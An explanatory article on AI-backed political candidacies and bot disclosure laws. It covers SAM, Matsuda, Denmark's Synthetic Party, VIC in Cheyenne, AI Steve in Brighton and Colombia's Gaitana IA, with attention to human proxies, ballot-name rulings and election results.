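# AI Candidates, AI-Voiced Campaigns and Laws That Make Bots Identify Themselves

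## What AI candidates, AI-voiced campaigns and bot disclosure laws are

An AI candidate is an AI system that a campaign presents to voters as the one they would be electing, regardless of whose name is on the ballot. In an AI-voiced campaign, software produces speech or conversation on behalf of a candidate, who may be a human politician. Bot disclosure laws require the people who run a chatbot or automated caller to tell the people it communicates with that it is a machine.

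All of this is recent. A project that billed itself as the world's first virtual politician went online in New Zealand in November 2017. Guglielmo, Staunæs and Malý, in *Synthetic Politics*, counted 56 AI-based political figures and tools worldwide between 2000 and 2025, nearly four-fifths of them from 2022 onwards. The count is broad and includes systems that never sought office. The early ones were mostly art projects and public-service assistants. The later ones include campaign avatars, government spokespersons, party figureheads and simulations of dead leaders, with clusters in India, Japan, Denmark, China and the UK. Asker Bryld Staunæs also took part in this history, as the creator of Denmark's Synthetic Party.

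### Four roles for an AI in a campaign

An AI can appear in an election in four main ways. These may all use the same technology, but they differ in whom the voter is electing, who controls the software, and whether the person whose name or voice it uses has agreed.

In the most literal version, the AI is the candidate. In 2024, the makers of two chatbots offered them to voters, VIC as mayor of Cheyenne and AI Steve as a member of parliament in Brighton. Each had a human proxy, a registered person who stood on its behalf and promised to act on its output. Popular Science's *AI candidates are running for office* points out that voters have to take this promise on trust, which is harder when the chatbot's policy conflicts with its creator's own interests. A campaign that doesn't intend to win can do without a proxy. Belarusian opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya put forward a chatbot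 called Yas Gaspadar for the country's parliament as a protest, and remarked that he could not be arrested.

A human candidate can also use software to do some of the talking to voters. A leaflet from Team Mirai, a Japanese party that the engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025, gives a telephone number where a "policy AI" takes voters' questions. If elected, the candidate on the leaflet would sit in parliament herself, and she has not promised to obey the software. She would also bear the embarrassment if it gave a caller a foolish answer.

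A campaign agent is a chatbot that talks with individual voters by text, phone or web on behalf of a campaign or an outside group. Outside groups run some of these agents, such as the AI texting agents in the 2026 US elections. The candidate who benefits may then have no say over what the agent tells people, and voters may struggle to tell whose argument they are hearing.

Impersonation means presenting synthetic speech or images as a real person without that person's consent. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire in January 2024 was a robocall (an automated phone call that plays an artificial or prerecorded voice) that used a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. A candidate who clones her own voice to greet voters may use the same software, but this isn't impersonation because she consents. The consent test works well enough for living people, but it is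 unclear how to apply it to the dead leaders in Guglielmo and colleagues' dataset, who cannot consent.

Some political AI fits none of these categories. The Albanian government created Diella, an AI "minister", and Albanians never had the chance to vote for or against it. ECPR, the European Consortium for Political Research, nevertheless lists Diella alongside AI Steve.

### Why a chatbot cannot stand

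Election laws usually let only natural persons run for office, the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies and other entities that can hold rights. A law can do this without mentioning machines. Many require a candidate to be a qualified elector, meaning a person entitled to vote, and define voters by citizenship, residence and age.

Wyoming's election code, for example, defines a qualified elector as a US citizen who genuinely lives in the state, has registered to vote and will be at least 18 on election day. It excludes anyone whom a court currently finds mentally incompetent, and anyone convicted of a felony unless the state has restored their voting rights. *AI Serving Elected Office*, an essay by Genya Coulter and Gregory Miller for an American election-technology institute, applies this test to a chatbot, half in jest. US immigration authorities had issued no guidance on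 citizenship for chatbots. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a candidate built on it would be only a few years old. The chatbot passes only the incompetence and felony clauses, because no court has found it incompetent or convicted it of a felony, and those clauses were written for people.

Danish law has a similar structure. Eligible voters can stand for election, but citizens under guardianship who have fully lost their legal capacity can neither vote nor stand, according to *Denmark, Early General Elections, 1 November 2022* (2023), a report by ODIHR, Europe's main election-observation body. Candidates must also announce their own candidacy, which a chatbot has no legal standing to do.

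None of these rules governs how elected officials make decisions, so a mayor may consult a spouse or a chatbot. This allows a person to run as a proxy for an AI. The registered person meets every requirement, and for eligibility purposes, a promise to follow a machine is no different from any other campaign promise.

### Bot disclosure and content labels

A bot disclosure is a statement that a person is communicating with a machine. It differs from a content label, which states that AI produced a recording, image or text. The two are easy to confuse because a modern chatbot is both the other party in the conversation and the source of the content.

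If a television advertisement shows an AI-generated picture of an opponent in handcuffs, viewers could mistake it for a photograph, and a content label would correct them. The advertisement doesn't need a bot disclosure, because viewers aren't conversing with a bot. An old-fashioned chatbot on a campaign website, which matches each question to an answer that staff wrote by hand, does need one, because voters may well think they are typing to a volunteer. Labeling the chatbot's answers "made with AI" would be false, since people wrote every word.

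A phone agent that answers questions in a clone of the candidate's voice needs two disclosures, because the caller should know both that no person is on the line and that the candidate never spoke those sentences. A volunteer who texts her neighbour in her own words doesn't need either one.

Bot disclosure rules are harder to apply when people and software work together. For example, a volunteer might press "send" on replies drafted by a language model, the kind of AI that generates text. A bot disclosure seems wrong because a human is at least nominally in the conversation, but the model still generates the answers to the voter's questions. Unless the rule covers such cases, a campaign could avoid disclosure by hiring someone to press the button.

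Both kinds of statement also leave things out. "You are chatting with an automated assistant" does not reveal who is paying for the assistant, which a voter might most want to know when an outside group is funding it. Listeners can learn from a label on a fake recording of a candidate that the voice is synthetic, but the candidate still has not consented to it.

### SAM, Matsuda and the Synthetic Party

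The 2017 New Zealand project was SAM, short for Semantic Analysis Machine. The entrepreneur Nick Gerritsen, the company Touchtech and researchers at Victoria University of Wellington launched it as a pilot on 15 November, a few weeks after a general election. People could chat with SAM on social media or fill in a survey on its website. Victoria University of Wellington's *Meet the world's first virtual politician* (2017) reports more than 2,000 Facebook messages a day and includes a pitch in SAM's name: "I will never forget or ignore what you tell me."

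The launch announcement, Scoop's *Meet SAM*, was more modest. The group would first research whether people would engage with a virtual politician at all, then look at whether it could build the software, which it hoped to have running for the next general election, in 2020. At launch, SAM held no office, probably could not legally run for one, and answered questions only on a pre-selected list of topics, according to The Quint's *New Zealand gets the world's first artificial intelligence politician SAM*.

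So SAM was closer to an opinion survey with a personality than to a candidate. Gerritsen himself compared it to polling, and thought a continuous conversation would work better. Walter Langelaar, one of the lead researchers at the university, wanted to go further and connect SAM to a blockchain-based contract system that could turn what people told it into policy, and even implement that policy. This was partly because companies were already using data to influence voters, as the Cambridge Analytica affair had suggested, and he preferred a system that the public could own.

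Michihito Matsuda got onto the ballot for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in April 2018, promising to let AI set policy from city data. According to BigDATAwire's *Next up for AI running for mayor* (2018), the software would weigh the pros and cons of petitions to the city, calculate what residents wanted and look for compromises where their wishes conflicted. Two businessmen backed the campaign, one a vice-president at SoftBank and the other formerly of Google Japan. Matsuda was a 44-year-old man acting as the AI candidate's human proxy, but some English-language coverage confused the two and reported that a robot named Michihito Matsuda was running.

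The incumbent, Hiroyuki Abe, won comfortably, and Matsuda came third with about 4,000 votes. Matsuda had run for the same office in 2014, and SoraNews24's *Candidate running for mayor in one of Tokyo's districts wants AI to* (2018) gives his total that year as 3,509, against 31,828 for Abe. He gained only about 500 votes in 2018, which is weak evidence that voters wanted government by AI.

The idea returned in the Tokyo governor's race of July 2024, this time with a candidate running under the name "AI Mayor" for an "AI Party". Machida City's *東京都知事選挙 候補者別得票数* (2024), the official count for one city within Tokyo, lists 61 votes for AI Mayor out of about 216,000 cast there. A person must have been behind the entry, since Japanese law allows only citizens to stand. Kunsthal Aarhus' *Synthetic Summit*, the programme of a Danish exhibition of AI politicians, lists AI Mayor and Matsuda together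 under the party's name.

Denmark's Synthetic Party began as an art project, set up in the spring of 2022 by the artist collective Computer Lars and the art and technology foundation MindFuture. Vice's *This Danish political party is led by an AI* dates the founding to May, though the founders date the state's recognition of the party to April. Its figurehead was a chatbot called Leader Lars, which drew on the policies of Danish fringe parties since 1970. The party aimed to represent the Danes who do not vote, about 20 percent by its estimate. It proposed, among other things, a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month (about $13,700), more than double the average salary. Staunæs told Vice that the policies could contradict one another and that this might even be interesting. Leader Lars would not be on any ballot, and the candidates would instead be humans "committed to acting as a medium for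 the AI."

The Synthetic Party's founders call it "officially" the world's first AI-driven party, though the word suggests more than the party had achieved. A new Danish party must first get its name approved by an electoral board, which had approved 230 names in three years, according to ODIHR. Getting onto the ballot is harder. Parties needed 20,182 declarations of support from voters to qualify for the election of 1 November 2022, and the Synthetic Party had 11 with weeks to go. It was not among the fourteen parties that stood.

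Staunæs nevertheless objected to projects like SAM, arguing that makers who present an AI as a person, so that it passes for an objective candidate, create something authoritarian. SAM's makers had advertised decisions "without bias", whereas Leader Lars was openly a blend of other people's opinions. The underlying question is whether a machine, or a person who has promised to follow one, could legitimately represent anybody.

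Experiments can also help answer two more practical questions. The first is whether people who learn that they are talking to a machine trust it less, argue with it more, or carry on as before. This matters because lawmakers have relied heavily on disclosure. The second is how voters respond when a machine asks for their vote. The early cases provide almost no evidence on this, because SAM launched without an election to stand in, the Synthetic Party fell 20,171 signatures short of getting on the ballot, and Matsuda's voters may have liked him rather than the idea of an AI candidate.

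## VIC in Cheyenne and AI Steve in Brighton, 2024

In the summer of 2024, two men stood for office on behalf of chatbots. Steve Endacott ran for the UK Parliament in Brighton Pavilion on 4 July, and Victor Miller ran in the 20 August primary for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. Both lost heavily. Election officials in both places had to work out who the candidate was, and those in Wyoming put their conclusions in writing and disagreed with each other.

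Miller wanted his chatbot, VIC, to make the decisions, while Endacott wanted AI Steve to collect his constituents' opinions to guide his votes.

### What Miller promised

Miller, 42, worked on the local library's grounds crew and helped visitors with their computers. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) traces his interest in chatbots to the day ChatGPT improved his résumé. He got the idea of running one for mayor after the city wrongly refused his public-records request for information about police officers' job descriptions, according to Fox Business' *Wyoming mayoral candidate promises to let OpenAI bot govern capital city*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. He thought an AI would not have made that mistake and began to wonder whether one would be a better mayor than any human.

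VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, was a custom chatbot that Miller built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Miller planned to cut ribbons, shake hands and tell VIC what he had learned at events, while VIC would decide whether to sign or veto legislation. He called himself its "meat avatar". He also planned to give it questions from constituents and reporters and print out the replies, according to Straight Arrow's *AI-assisted mayoral candidate in Wyoming sparks legal questions*, and he promised that it would do "100% of the voting" on long documents that he had no intention of reading. In a television interview reported by The Hill, he said that VIC would use the supporting documents and its information about Cheyenne to answer yes or no, and he would then cast the vote.

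This is about as complete a promise as a human proxy can make, since Miller would never check the answer. But he would still have had a lot of influence, because someone has to choose which documents the chatbot reads and how to word the question, and a language model's answer can depend on both. The procedure would also cover only part of the job. Ballotpedia's *City elections in Cheyenne, Wyoming (2026)* explains that Cheyenne has a strong-mayor system, in which the mayor is the city's chief executive and the council is its legislature. Much of a chief executive's work doesn't involve yes-or-no decisions on documents.

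Miller introduced VIC to voters at a sparsely attended meet-and-greet at the library. After a short slide show, he let VIC take questions through a Mac mini and an iPad. It paused after each question, then replied in a male-sounding voice. When one person asked how it would handle decisions that affect many people, VIC recommended balancing data with human empathy and outlined a six-part plan. In an interview, it opposed banning books but suggested a "balanced approach".

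These are the answers one would expect from ChatGPT, and Miller didn't claim otherwise. When Thier asked about VIC's politics, Miller said they were those of a mainstream OpenAI model, pragmatic and centrist, perhaps leaning a little left. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Post that he found it hard to discuss the "risks" of an AI mayor. He compared it to replacing a car with a large cardboard cutout of a car, which leaves you without a car.

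### How AI Steve was supposed to make policy

Endacott, a 59-year-old semi-retired businessman, also said that politics was broken, but he had a practical problem too. He kept a house in Brighton but had moved with his new wife to Rochdale, some 200 miles north. In his statement to voters on Democracy Club's *AI Steve* (2024), a page on a British voter-information site, he admitted that this limited his time to talk to people in the constituency. AI Steve would be available around the clock instead. The avatar used technology from a company called Neural Voice and could hold up to 10,000 conversations at once, according to NDTV's *UK Says No To AI. Virtual Candidate Finishes Last In Polls* (2024).

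The plan for turning those conversations into policy had several steps:

1. Constituents would talk to AI Steve and leave their opinions and ideas.
2. A team of local "creators" would turn this material into policies.
3. A separate team of "validators" would vote on whether each policy made sense to the average constituent.
4. Endacott would "physically" attend Parliament and vote as the feedback guided him.

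Endacott set out the roles of creators and validators in an interview with Booker-Lewis (2024), in *Election Q&A with Steve AI*. Having two teams makes sense because the people who volunteer to write policy are likely to be enthusiasts, and someone less invested should be able to stop them. But the validators' approval means little without a threshold, and neither the interview nor the statement to voters specifies one, how many validators there would be, or who would choose them. If six out of ten validators approved a policy, a constituent could not have told from either document whether Endacott was bound by it.

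The scheme also fits an MP's job poorly, because creators and validators produce policies, while an MP mostly votes on other people's bills, on a timetable set by others. A reader commenting under the interview made a similar objection, adding that an opposition backbencher would be lucky to get one bill of his own passed in a career. The scheme could be adapted by, for example, asking validators how to vote on each bill, but that would require frequent votes from unpaid commuters and pensioners, and Endacott did not describe any such arrangement.

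On election day, a vote for AI Steve was still a vote for Endacott's own policies, along with a procedure for changing them later. He acknowledged in his statement that he "created many of the initial policy ideas". He wanted to renationalise the water companies, raise national insurance (a tax on earnings) from 8 to 12 percent to pay for health and school buildings, put AI receptionists in doctors' surgeries, and see an immediate ceasefire in Gaza.

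Endacott's promise was also looser than Miller's, since feedback would "guide" his votes, which left room for judgement. The software had a smaller role too. Endacott could have run the same scheme more slowly with a clipboard and a mailing list, while Miller's campaign could not have existed without a chatbot.

### The argument over VIC's eligibility

Miller filed his application in person on 31 May 2024. Candidates had to give their name on the city's form "exactly as you wish it to appear on the ballot", and he wrote "Vic". City Clerk Kristina Jones certified the application, and the city listed Vic on its website among the candidates for mayor.

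Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state and top election official, objected next, after receiving a complaint. On 10 June he wrote to Jones and asked her to reject the application. *Chuck Gray Wants To Shut Down Wyoming's First AI Candidate* (Wolfson, 2024) reports two arguments from the letter. On eligibility, Gray accepted that Miller was a qualified elector but argued that VIC could not run because it was not a real person, a US citizen or 18 years old.

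Gray also argued that even if Miller was the candidate, giving "VIC" instead of a full name might break the law. This was less convincing than the point about eligibility. Wyoming law calls for the name by which a candidate is "generally known", and Wolfson points out that it does not specifically require a surname. Miller complained that nobody had minded when the sitting mayor left out his middle name. He challenged Gray to a spelling contest against VIC, and offered to add his surname if Gray wanted it.

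Jones replied two days later that she disagreed, in a letter described in *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK* (Wolfson, 2024). She argued that Miller had filled in the paperwork, given his own contact details and met the legal definition of a candidate. She knew that he had since told reporters that the bot was the true candidate, but this did not change her analysis. She wrote that a man who chooses to take direction from a bot "is still the candidate for election per his application". She also argued that a city clerk has no authority to interfere with a candidate's choice of name, and that only county or state officials do.

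So Gray and Jones agreed that Miller could run and that VIC could not. They disagreed about which of them had applied.

They also had different powers. In Wyoming, the municipal clerk certifies candidates for city office. The secretary of state must ensure that officials apply the election code uniformly, so Gray could write a stern letter but could not remove a candidate for mayor. He conceded in a radio interview that the decision lay with Debra Lee, the Laramie County clerk, according to KGAB's *Secretary Of State Says AI Candidate Can't Run Under Wyoming Law*. Lee, whose office prepares the ballots, consulted the county attorney. She called the matter "new territory" in remarks to the local press that the News Letter Journal carried.

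Lee published her decision on 5 July, in Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024). Her reasoning goes like this:

1. Only qualified electors can be candidates.
2. Miller, a registered voter, submitted the application in person. He is therefore the candidate, and he goes on the ballot.
3. To prevent confusion, the law may allow a ballot to carry the name by which a candidate is generally known.
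4. Miller is not generally known as VIC. In "countless interviews" he had kept himself, the meat avatar, separate from the program he called VIC.
5. Listing VIC would therefore break the law and confuse voters. VIC is not a registered voter and cannot run.

Lee sided with Jones on who had applied and with Gray on the name. The fourth step mattered most, and Miller had supplied the evidence for it by telling reporters for weeks that VIC was someone, or at least something, other than him. "Vic" is a common short form of Victor, and Miller would have had a decent claim to the name if everyone in Cheyenne had called him that.

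He responded by swapping the names. He told the Post that he would go by Vic from then on and that the bot would be VICTOR, for "Virtual Integrated Citizen, The Official Robot".

Lee's decision did not restrict what Miller could promise. He could tell voters that a chatbot would run the city, as long as the ballot had his own name on it. Wolfson had predicted roughly this outcome in June, writing that if Miller had filed under his own name and told the public how he would use VIC, there would probably be very little legal ground to stop him.

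### Whether VIC was ever on the ballot

Press accounts conflict over VIC's place on the ballot. Thier writes that VIC's name was originally on the ballot in place of Miller's. NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election* calls Miller the first candidate to put an AI chatbot on a ballot. Nover, writing for GZERO Media while the investigation was still open, says state rules prevented Miller from registering the candidate solely as VIC.

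The county's records show that VIC was never on the ballot. "Vic" appeared on Miller's application and on the city's online list of candidates. The city then passed his request to use the name to the county clerk, according to NBC News' *An AI bot for mayor?*. Laramie County (2024) put its sample ballots online on 5 July, the day Lee announced that VIC would not appear, and early voting did not begin until 23 July. The official results list Victor Miller. Thier probably mistook the city's candidate list for a ballot, an easy mistake because Miller himself was saying that AI was on the ballot.

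### The name and the seat in Brighton

British officials handled the name differently. UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*, the official result, lists Endacott, an independent, as "AI, Steve", with AI as his surname. It also lists a Citizen Skwith, who stood for the satirical Official Monster Raving Loony Party. These entries suggest that British officials are fairly relaxed about what candidates call themselves.

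NDTV reports that the Electoral Commission, the UK's election watchdog, clarified before the vote that if AI Steve won, Endacott, not the AI, would become the member of parliament. Wyoming's officials reached the same conclusion about Miller, and in both countries the law recognised only the human proxy.

The two approaches mislead different voters. A Cheyenne voter who had not followed the news saw an ordinary name and could have voted for Miller without learning that he planned to do whatever a chatbot told him. Brighton voters got a hint from the name of what was unusual about the candidate, but they could also have concluded that they could send a machine to Parliament, and the Commission's clarification helped only those who saw it. Lee's worry about confusion therefore applies rather well to Brighton. If officials want ballots to show who will hold the office, they should require the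 proxy's name, as Lee did, and leave the campaign and the press to explain the promise.

### The results

AI Steve received 179 of 52,363 valid votes, or 0.3 percent, and came last of eight candidates. Carl Buckfield of the small Social Democratic Party finished five votes ahead of AI Steve, and Citizen Skwith finished 78 ahead. Siân Berry held the seat for the Green Party with 28,809 votes. Endacott lost his deposit because candidates must win more than 5 percent of the vote to keep it.

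Miller did better. Laramie County's *Election Summary Results Report* (2024) gives him 327 of 11,036 votes, or 3.0 percent, placing him fourth of the six named candidates. The incumbent, Patrick Collins, with 6,286 votes, and Rick Coppinger, with 2,787, advanced to the general election. Miller told Thier he was heartened because he had only a handful of friends and relatives in town, so most of his voters must have been strangers. Gray, whom she also interviewed, concluded that the AI message "did not resonate with voters". Neither total distinguishes voters' opinions of the AI from their opinions of the man running with it.

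### When the supplier switches a candidate off

Gray could not remove VIC from the race. OpenAI came closer, because its usage policies banned political campaigning with its models.

OpenAI had already enforced this ban once. In January 2024 it suspended the developer behind Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. An outside group supporting Phillips had commissioned the bot to talk to voters. Phillips remained a candidate and could still give speeches without it.

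The same rule had more serious consequences for VIC. In June, OpenAI shut down the public version, so voters could no longer chat with it, though Miller still could. OpenAI later closed his account and promised to watch for duplicates. The day before his library event, Miller opened a new account with a different email address and built a second VIC, which OpenAI didn't catch. Thier found "VIC 2.0" still running after the election, and Miller told her it worked exactly like the original.

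This enforcement was not very effective, but it shows how much an AI candidate depends on its supplier. Election officials had to give reasons for excluding VIC from the ballot, and Miller threatened them with a federal lawsuit, whereas OpenAI only had to apply its terms of service.

Had Miller won, VIC would still have depended on OpenAI. The company's ban concerned campaigning, so it might not have objected to a mayor using its model in office. But if it had objected, or had retired GPT-4, Miller would have had to make decisions himself or switch to a model nobody had voted for. An update to the model could matter just as much, since its answers on tax or policing might shift, in effect giving Cheyenne a slightly different mayor. Residents would have no say in the change and might not notice it.

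Miller told Wired that if OpenAI cut him off, he would move to Llama 3, a Meta model that anyone can download and run on their own computer. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the Post that shutting down a campaign like this one is nearly impossible because other companies have no ban on campaigning like OpenAI's. Miller has since worked on a custom-made AI for governance, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026).

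If Miller ran his own model, no company could switch off his candidate, but he would control it himself. Whoever runs the software can change its instructions or retrain it, so a proxy who disliked an answer could adjust the model until it gave one he preferred, then truthfully say he had obeyed it. A mayor would find it harder to manipulate a large supplier with no interest in Cheyenne's zoning disputes, so it isn't obvious which arrangement a voter should prefer.

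### The Cheyenne campaigns of 2026

After conceding in 2024, Miller announced a new organisation, the Rational Governance Alliance, to let AI take over decisions in public office while humans handle the legal and physical side. He also found a second proxy in his nephew Landon Miller, 19, who would run for Cheyenne's city council in Ward 1 and hand the seat to VIC. A news release quoted by KGAB said Landon "doesn't care about politics" and compared him to Rosa Parks and the Wright brothers.

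On 19 May 2026 Miller announced that he would also run, for the US Senate. The two applications were a fairly good test of what Wyoming law prohibits, because uncle and nephew made the same pledge but differed in the name they used.

Landon Miller used his full name. The city clerk listed him as one of nine candidates in Ward 1, according to KOWB's *Artificial Intelligence Run For Wyoming U.S. Senate Seat Rejected*.

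Victor Miller applied to run in the Republican primary as just "Victor". This time the application went to Gray's own office, which rejected it. Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026) cites the rules on ballot names as the reason. The office asked Miller to resubmit the form in line with those rules and to clarify that he was a qualified elector "rather than an AI bot". He never did so, and instead asked a federal court for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that would have blocked the rejection while the case went on. On 29 May Judge Alan B. Johnson refused, finding that Miller was unlikely to win and had not suffered irreparable harm.

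Miller then amended his complaint. *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (McFarland, 2026) describes a version filed the following Monday, with eleven claims under the US and Wyoming constitutions and state law. Miller mainly argues that he is generally known as "Victor". Newspapers call him Victor Miller, he says, only because their style rules require a full name on first mention. No other Victor was running for the seat. Forcing him to add a surname would therefore, he argues, compel speech in breach of the First Amendment. He also alleges unequal treatment, since he believes no other candidate in Wyoming had to confirm in writing that they were a person.

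Miller's argument about the name has some merit. Victor, unlike VIC, is his name, and the statute still doesn't mention surnames. But he had again weakened his own case by announcing in 2024 that the bot would be called VICTOR, so "Victor" on a ballot could have meant either of them. Gray's office could answer the charge of unequal treatment by pointing out that no other candidate had promised to give his place on the ballot to a machine.

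Gray's public explanation was broader than the legal ground for the rejection. He said that "both state and federal law are clear" that a candidate must be a human being and not a bot. But Miller is a human being, and Gray had accepted in 2024 that he was a qualified elector. If the pledge to VIC had been the obstacle, it should also have kept Landon off the council list.

In early June 2026, Miller's amended lawsuit was still pending and he was not in the Senate primary. He called the meat avatar system "bulletproof". The council campaign had not put an AI on the ballot either. The city's list for the 18 August primary named Landon Miller, not VIC. If he had won, he would have held the seat himself and could have stopped listening to VIC at any time.

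## Gaitana IA in Colombia, 2026

Colombians voting for Congress on 8 March 2026 could mark "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence, in a contest for seats reserved for Indigenous communities. The letters stood for Gaitana IA, an avatar with blue skin, feather ornaments and a robotic voice. It campaigned for environmental protection and animal rights. Lozada and Chandran report in *An AI avatar is running to represent Indigenous voters in Colombia* that Carlos Redondo, an engineer from the Zenú people of the Caribbean coast, created it with other members of his community and named it after a sixteenth-century Indigenous leader.

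Gaitana's makers promised that its users would decide how it voted. This puts it closer to AI Steve, with its teams of creators and validators, than to VIC, which was supposed to make decisions itself. Gaitana's makers also said how many people would have to agree, which Endacott never did, but they gave two different answers.

### Two people and two letters

*'Gaitana IA'* (Acosta, 2026) reports that Redondo stood for the Senate and Luz Rincón, a sociologist from the Embera-Katío people, for the House of Representatives. Colombian law does not allow non-human candidates. The electoral authorities therefore approved two people who would take the seats and follow Gaitana's directives, according to Ynetnews' *AI enters politics*. Both were human proxies, like Miller and Endacott.

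After the election, Acosta still considered it an open question why the Registraduría, the agency that registers candidates, had allowed the candidacy. The simplest explanation is that the applicants were human, as in Cheyenne. Otieno's *AI candidate to run in Colombia's legislative elections* describes a debate over whether the candidacy was legal, because candidates must be natural persons, but Redondo and Rincón both met that requirement.

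Pulse's *Meet Gaitana, the Digital Candidate on Colombia’s Ballot* reports that the authorities called the candidacy legally registered and said the ballot would identify it as artificial intelligence. The rules allowed two individuals to run under that label, so Pulse goes too far in taking this as a sign that existing rules can accommodate campaigns driven by technology instead of a traditional individual candidate.

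The label "IA" is harder to defend than the registration. Cheyenne's county clerk would not print even "Vic", and "IA" is not anyone's name. Like "AI, Steve" in Brighton, it could make voters think they were electing a machine. Natalia Aase, a co-founder of the project, complained to Acosta that local media had talked about an AI going to Congress when "they are humans leading the project". The campaign is partly to blame for that, because it asks people to mark "IA".

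### What the Indigenous seats require

Colombia's constitution sets stricter requirements for candidates seeking to represent Indigenous communities in the Senate than Wyoming's rule that a candidate for mayor must be a qualified elector. Under Article 171, they must have held a position of traditional authority in their community or led an Indigenous organisation. The organisation must certify this, and the interior ministry must countersign the certificate.

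A citizen can use this rule to challenge a registration. According to an order by Consejo Nacional Electoral (2026), the national electoral council, Jhon Jairo Quintero Navarro asked the council to remove several candidates for the Indigenous seat in the House, including one endorsed by a Zenú association. His evidence was a ministry reply, obtained by the president of the Indigenous party MAIS, showing that these candidates had never asked for a countersignature. On 25 February, eleven days before the vote, the council gave the association twelve working hours to respond.

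The council did not always side with the challenger. On 4 March it refused to revoke the registration of Luz Emilse Panchi, a Senate candidate from the Regional Indigenous Council of Cauca. After the election, Consejo Nacional Electoral's *Resolución Sala Plena No. 1559 de 2026* (2026) declared that a request to reconsider the refusal had been abandoned.

Both cases concerned whether a particular person had the right standing in an Indigenous community, though neither involved Gaitana. Redondo would have needed a certificate for the Senate. Acosta describes him as a mechatronics engineer from the Zenú community, which doesn't establish whether he had led an organisation or held traditional office.

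Rincón's position is less clear. Article 171 mentions only the Senate, and Quintero Navarro argued that the same requirement covers the House. It is also uncertain which House seat she wanted. ABColombia's *Colombia’s 2026 Congressional Elections and the Road Ahead to the Presidential Race* counts a single Indigenous seat in the House, while Acosta ties her candidacy to the northern department of Sucre. If she stood for one of Sucre's ordinary seats, the argument about certificates would not affect her.

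The requirement fits poorly with what Gaitana's makers proposed. It makes sense if a representative's experience of leading a community will shape how they vote. Under Gaitana's scheme, the ministry would be checking the leadership record of someone who had promised only to pass on the result of an online count. A defender of the scheme could answer that good Indigenous leaders already follow what their community agrees. But that answer works only if the community and the users who vote online are roughly the same people, and they may not have been.

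Sources describe very different electorates for the Indigenous seat. Acosta writes that Colombian citizens in general could subscribe to the platform. Ynetnews puts the membership at more than 10,000, including Indigenous and Afro-Colombian people. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race* says the software sends its summaries of bills to the Zenú community.

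Open membership is easier to justify because any voter can help elect Colombia's Indigenous senators, although the country restricts who can stand for those seats. The Registraduría's *Protocolo entrega tarjetas electorales elecciones 8 marzo 2026* told polling officials to offer every voter both the national and the Indigenous Senate ballots and let the voter choose one. Since non-Indigenous voters could help elect Redondo, it isn't absurd to let them help instruct him too.

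### How a bill would become a vote

Redondo and Aase each described part of the procedure. Put together, it runs like this:

1. People subscribe through a link and propose subjects for debate, such as healthcare or women's rights. What they write also feeds the platform's database.
2. The software organises these contributions. When a bill comes before Congress, it also condenses the text for members. In Redondo's example, a 200-page bill becomes five infographics.
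3. Members give their views. The software sorts the responses into "yes" and "no" and counts them.
4. If enough people agree, Redondo and Rincón vote accordingly in their chambers.

This fits a legislator's job better than AI Steve's scheme did, because it can start from a bill someone else has written. But bills change as they go through Congress, and a senator wouldn't know from a "yes" to the version in the infographics what to do about an amendment that removes half of it.

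The accounts differ on what "enough people" means. According to Ynetnews, the side with more than 50 percent support determines the vote. Aase told Acosta that at least 100 people must approve a decision. Neither account cites written rules for the project.

The two rules can give opposite results. If 120 members respond to a bill, with 70 in favour and 50 against, Redondo votes yes under the majority rule, but the bill is 30 supporters short under the rule that requires 100. If 1,000 members respond and 300 are in favour, the bill has more than the required 100 supporters but loses the majority vote.

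Both rules could apply at once. Redondo was explaining how to vote on other people's bills, where a senator has to choose a side. Aase had been talking about initiatives that start with users, where it would make sense to require some minimum support before drafting a law. The hundred could also be a kind of minimum turnout for the majority vote. These are guesses, and even if one is right, it doesn't settle what the proxies should do when there is a majority of fewer than a hundred.

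Ynetnews describes the 50 percent threshold as a share of responses. If so, 61 people out of 120 could settle a vote. Requiring a majority of the whole membership would take more than 5,000 people for every bill, which few online communities could sustain. But a hundred people is only about 1 percent of the claimed membership, and any scheme of this kind faces the problem of whether so few could legitimately instruct a senator.

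It is also unclear how much freedom the proxies would have. Ynetnews reports that they act on Gaitana's directives, but Acosta quotes Aase as saying that once users reached a consensus, the people in Congress would "decide the direction of the proposed laws". That could leave them a good deal of discretion, since laws with the same aim can differ in cost, scope and who enforces them.

### Participatory and generative AI

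Aase insisted that Gaitana was "participatory" AI, not generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. "It is not ChatGPT", she told Acosta, explaining that it organises the information users provide. The distinction helps clarify whose opinions count. VIC's answer to a question about banning books came from OpenAI's model, whereas if Gaitana worked as Aase described, a position on fishing rights would come from people who had written in about fishing.

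But "participatory" describes where the opinions come from, and "generative" describes how software produces its output, so a system can be both. Some tasks Redondo gave Gaitana look generative. Condensing 200 pages into five infographics means deciding what to leave out and summarizing the rest. A team could do this by hand, but Redondo said Gaitana would do it. Whoever or whatever makes the infographics has a lot of influence, because most members will rely on them to vote and won't read the bill.

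Sorting the answers can also involve judgement. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes members giving "yes" and "no" verdicts, which would only need to be counted. Ynetnews describes members expressing views that the software then reduces to "yes" or "no". In that case, someone who writes that she supports the bill if it exempts small fishing boats could be counted as either. Redondo conceded that the aggregation of diverse opinions needed improvement, which probably applies to cases like this.

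The founders also claim that Gaitana digitises a Zenú practice. According to Aase, people aged 14 to 25 from Reparo Torrente, a Zenú community in Coveñas, developed the tool. The team studied democratic models abroad, including Norway's, and concluded that their own community already had one that worked well. In this model, men, women and young people gather around tables to discuss a subject, such as women's health or local fishing, until they reach a consensus.

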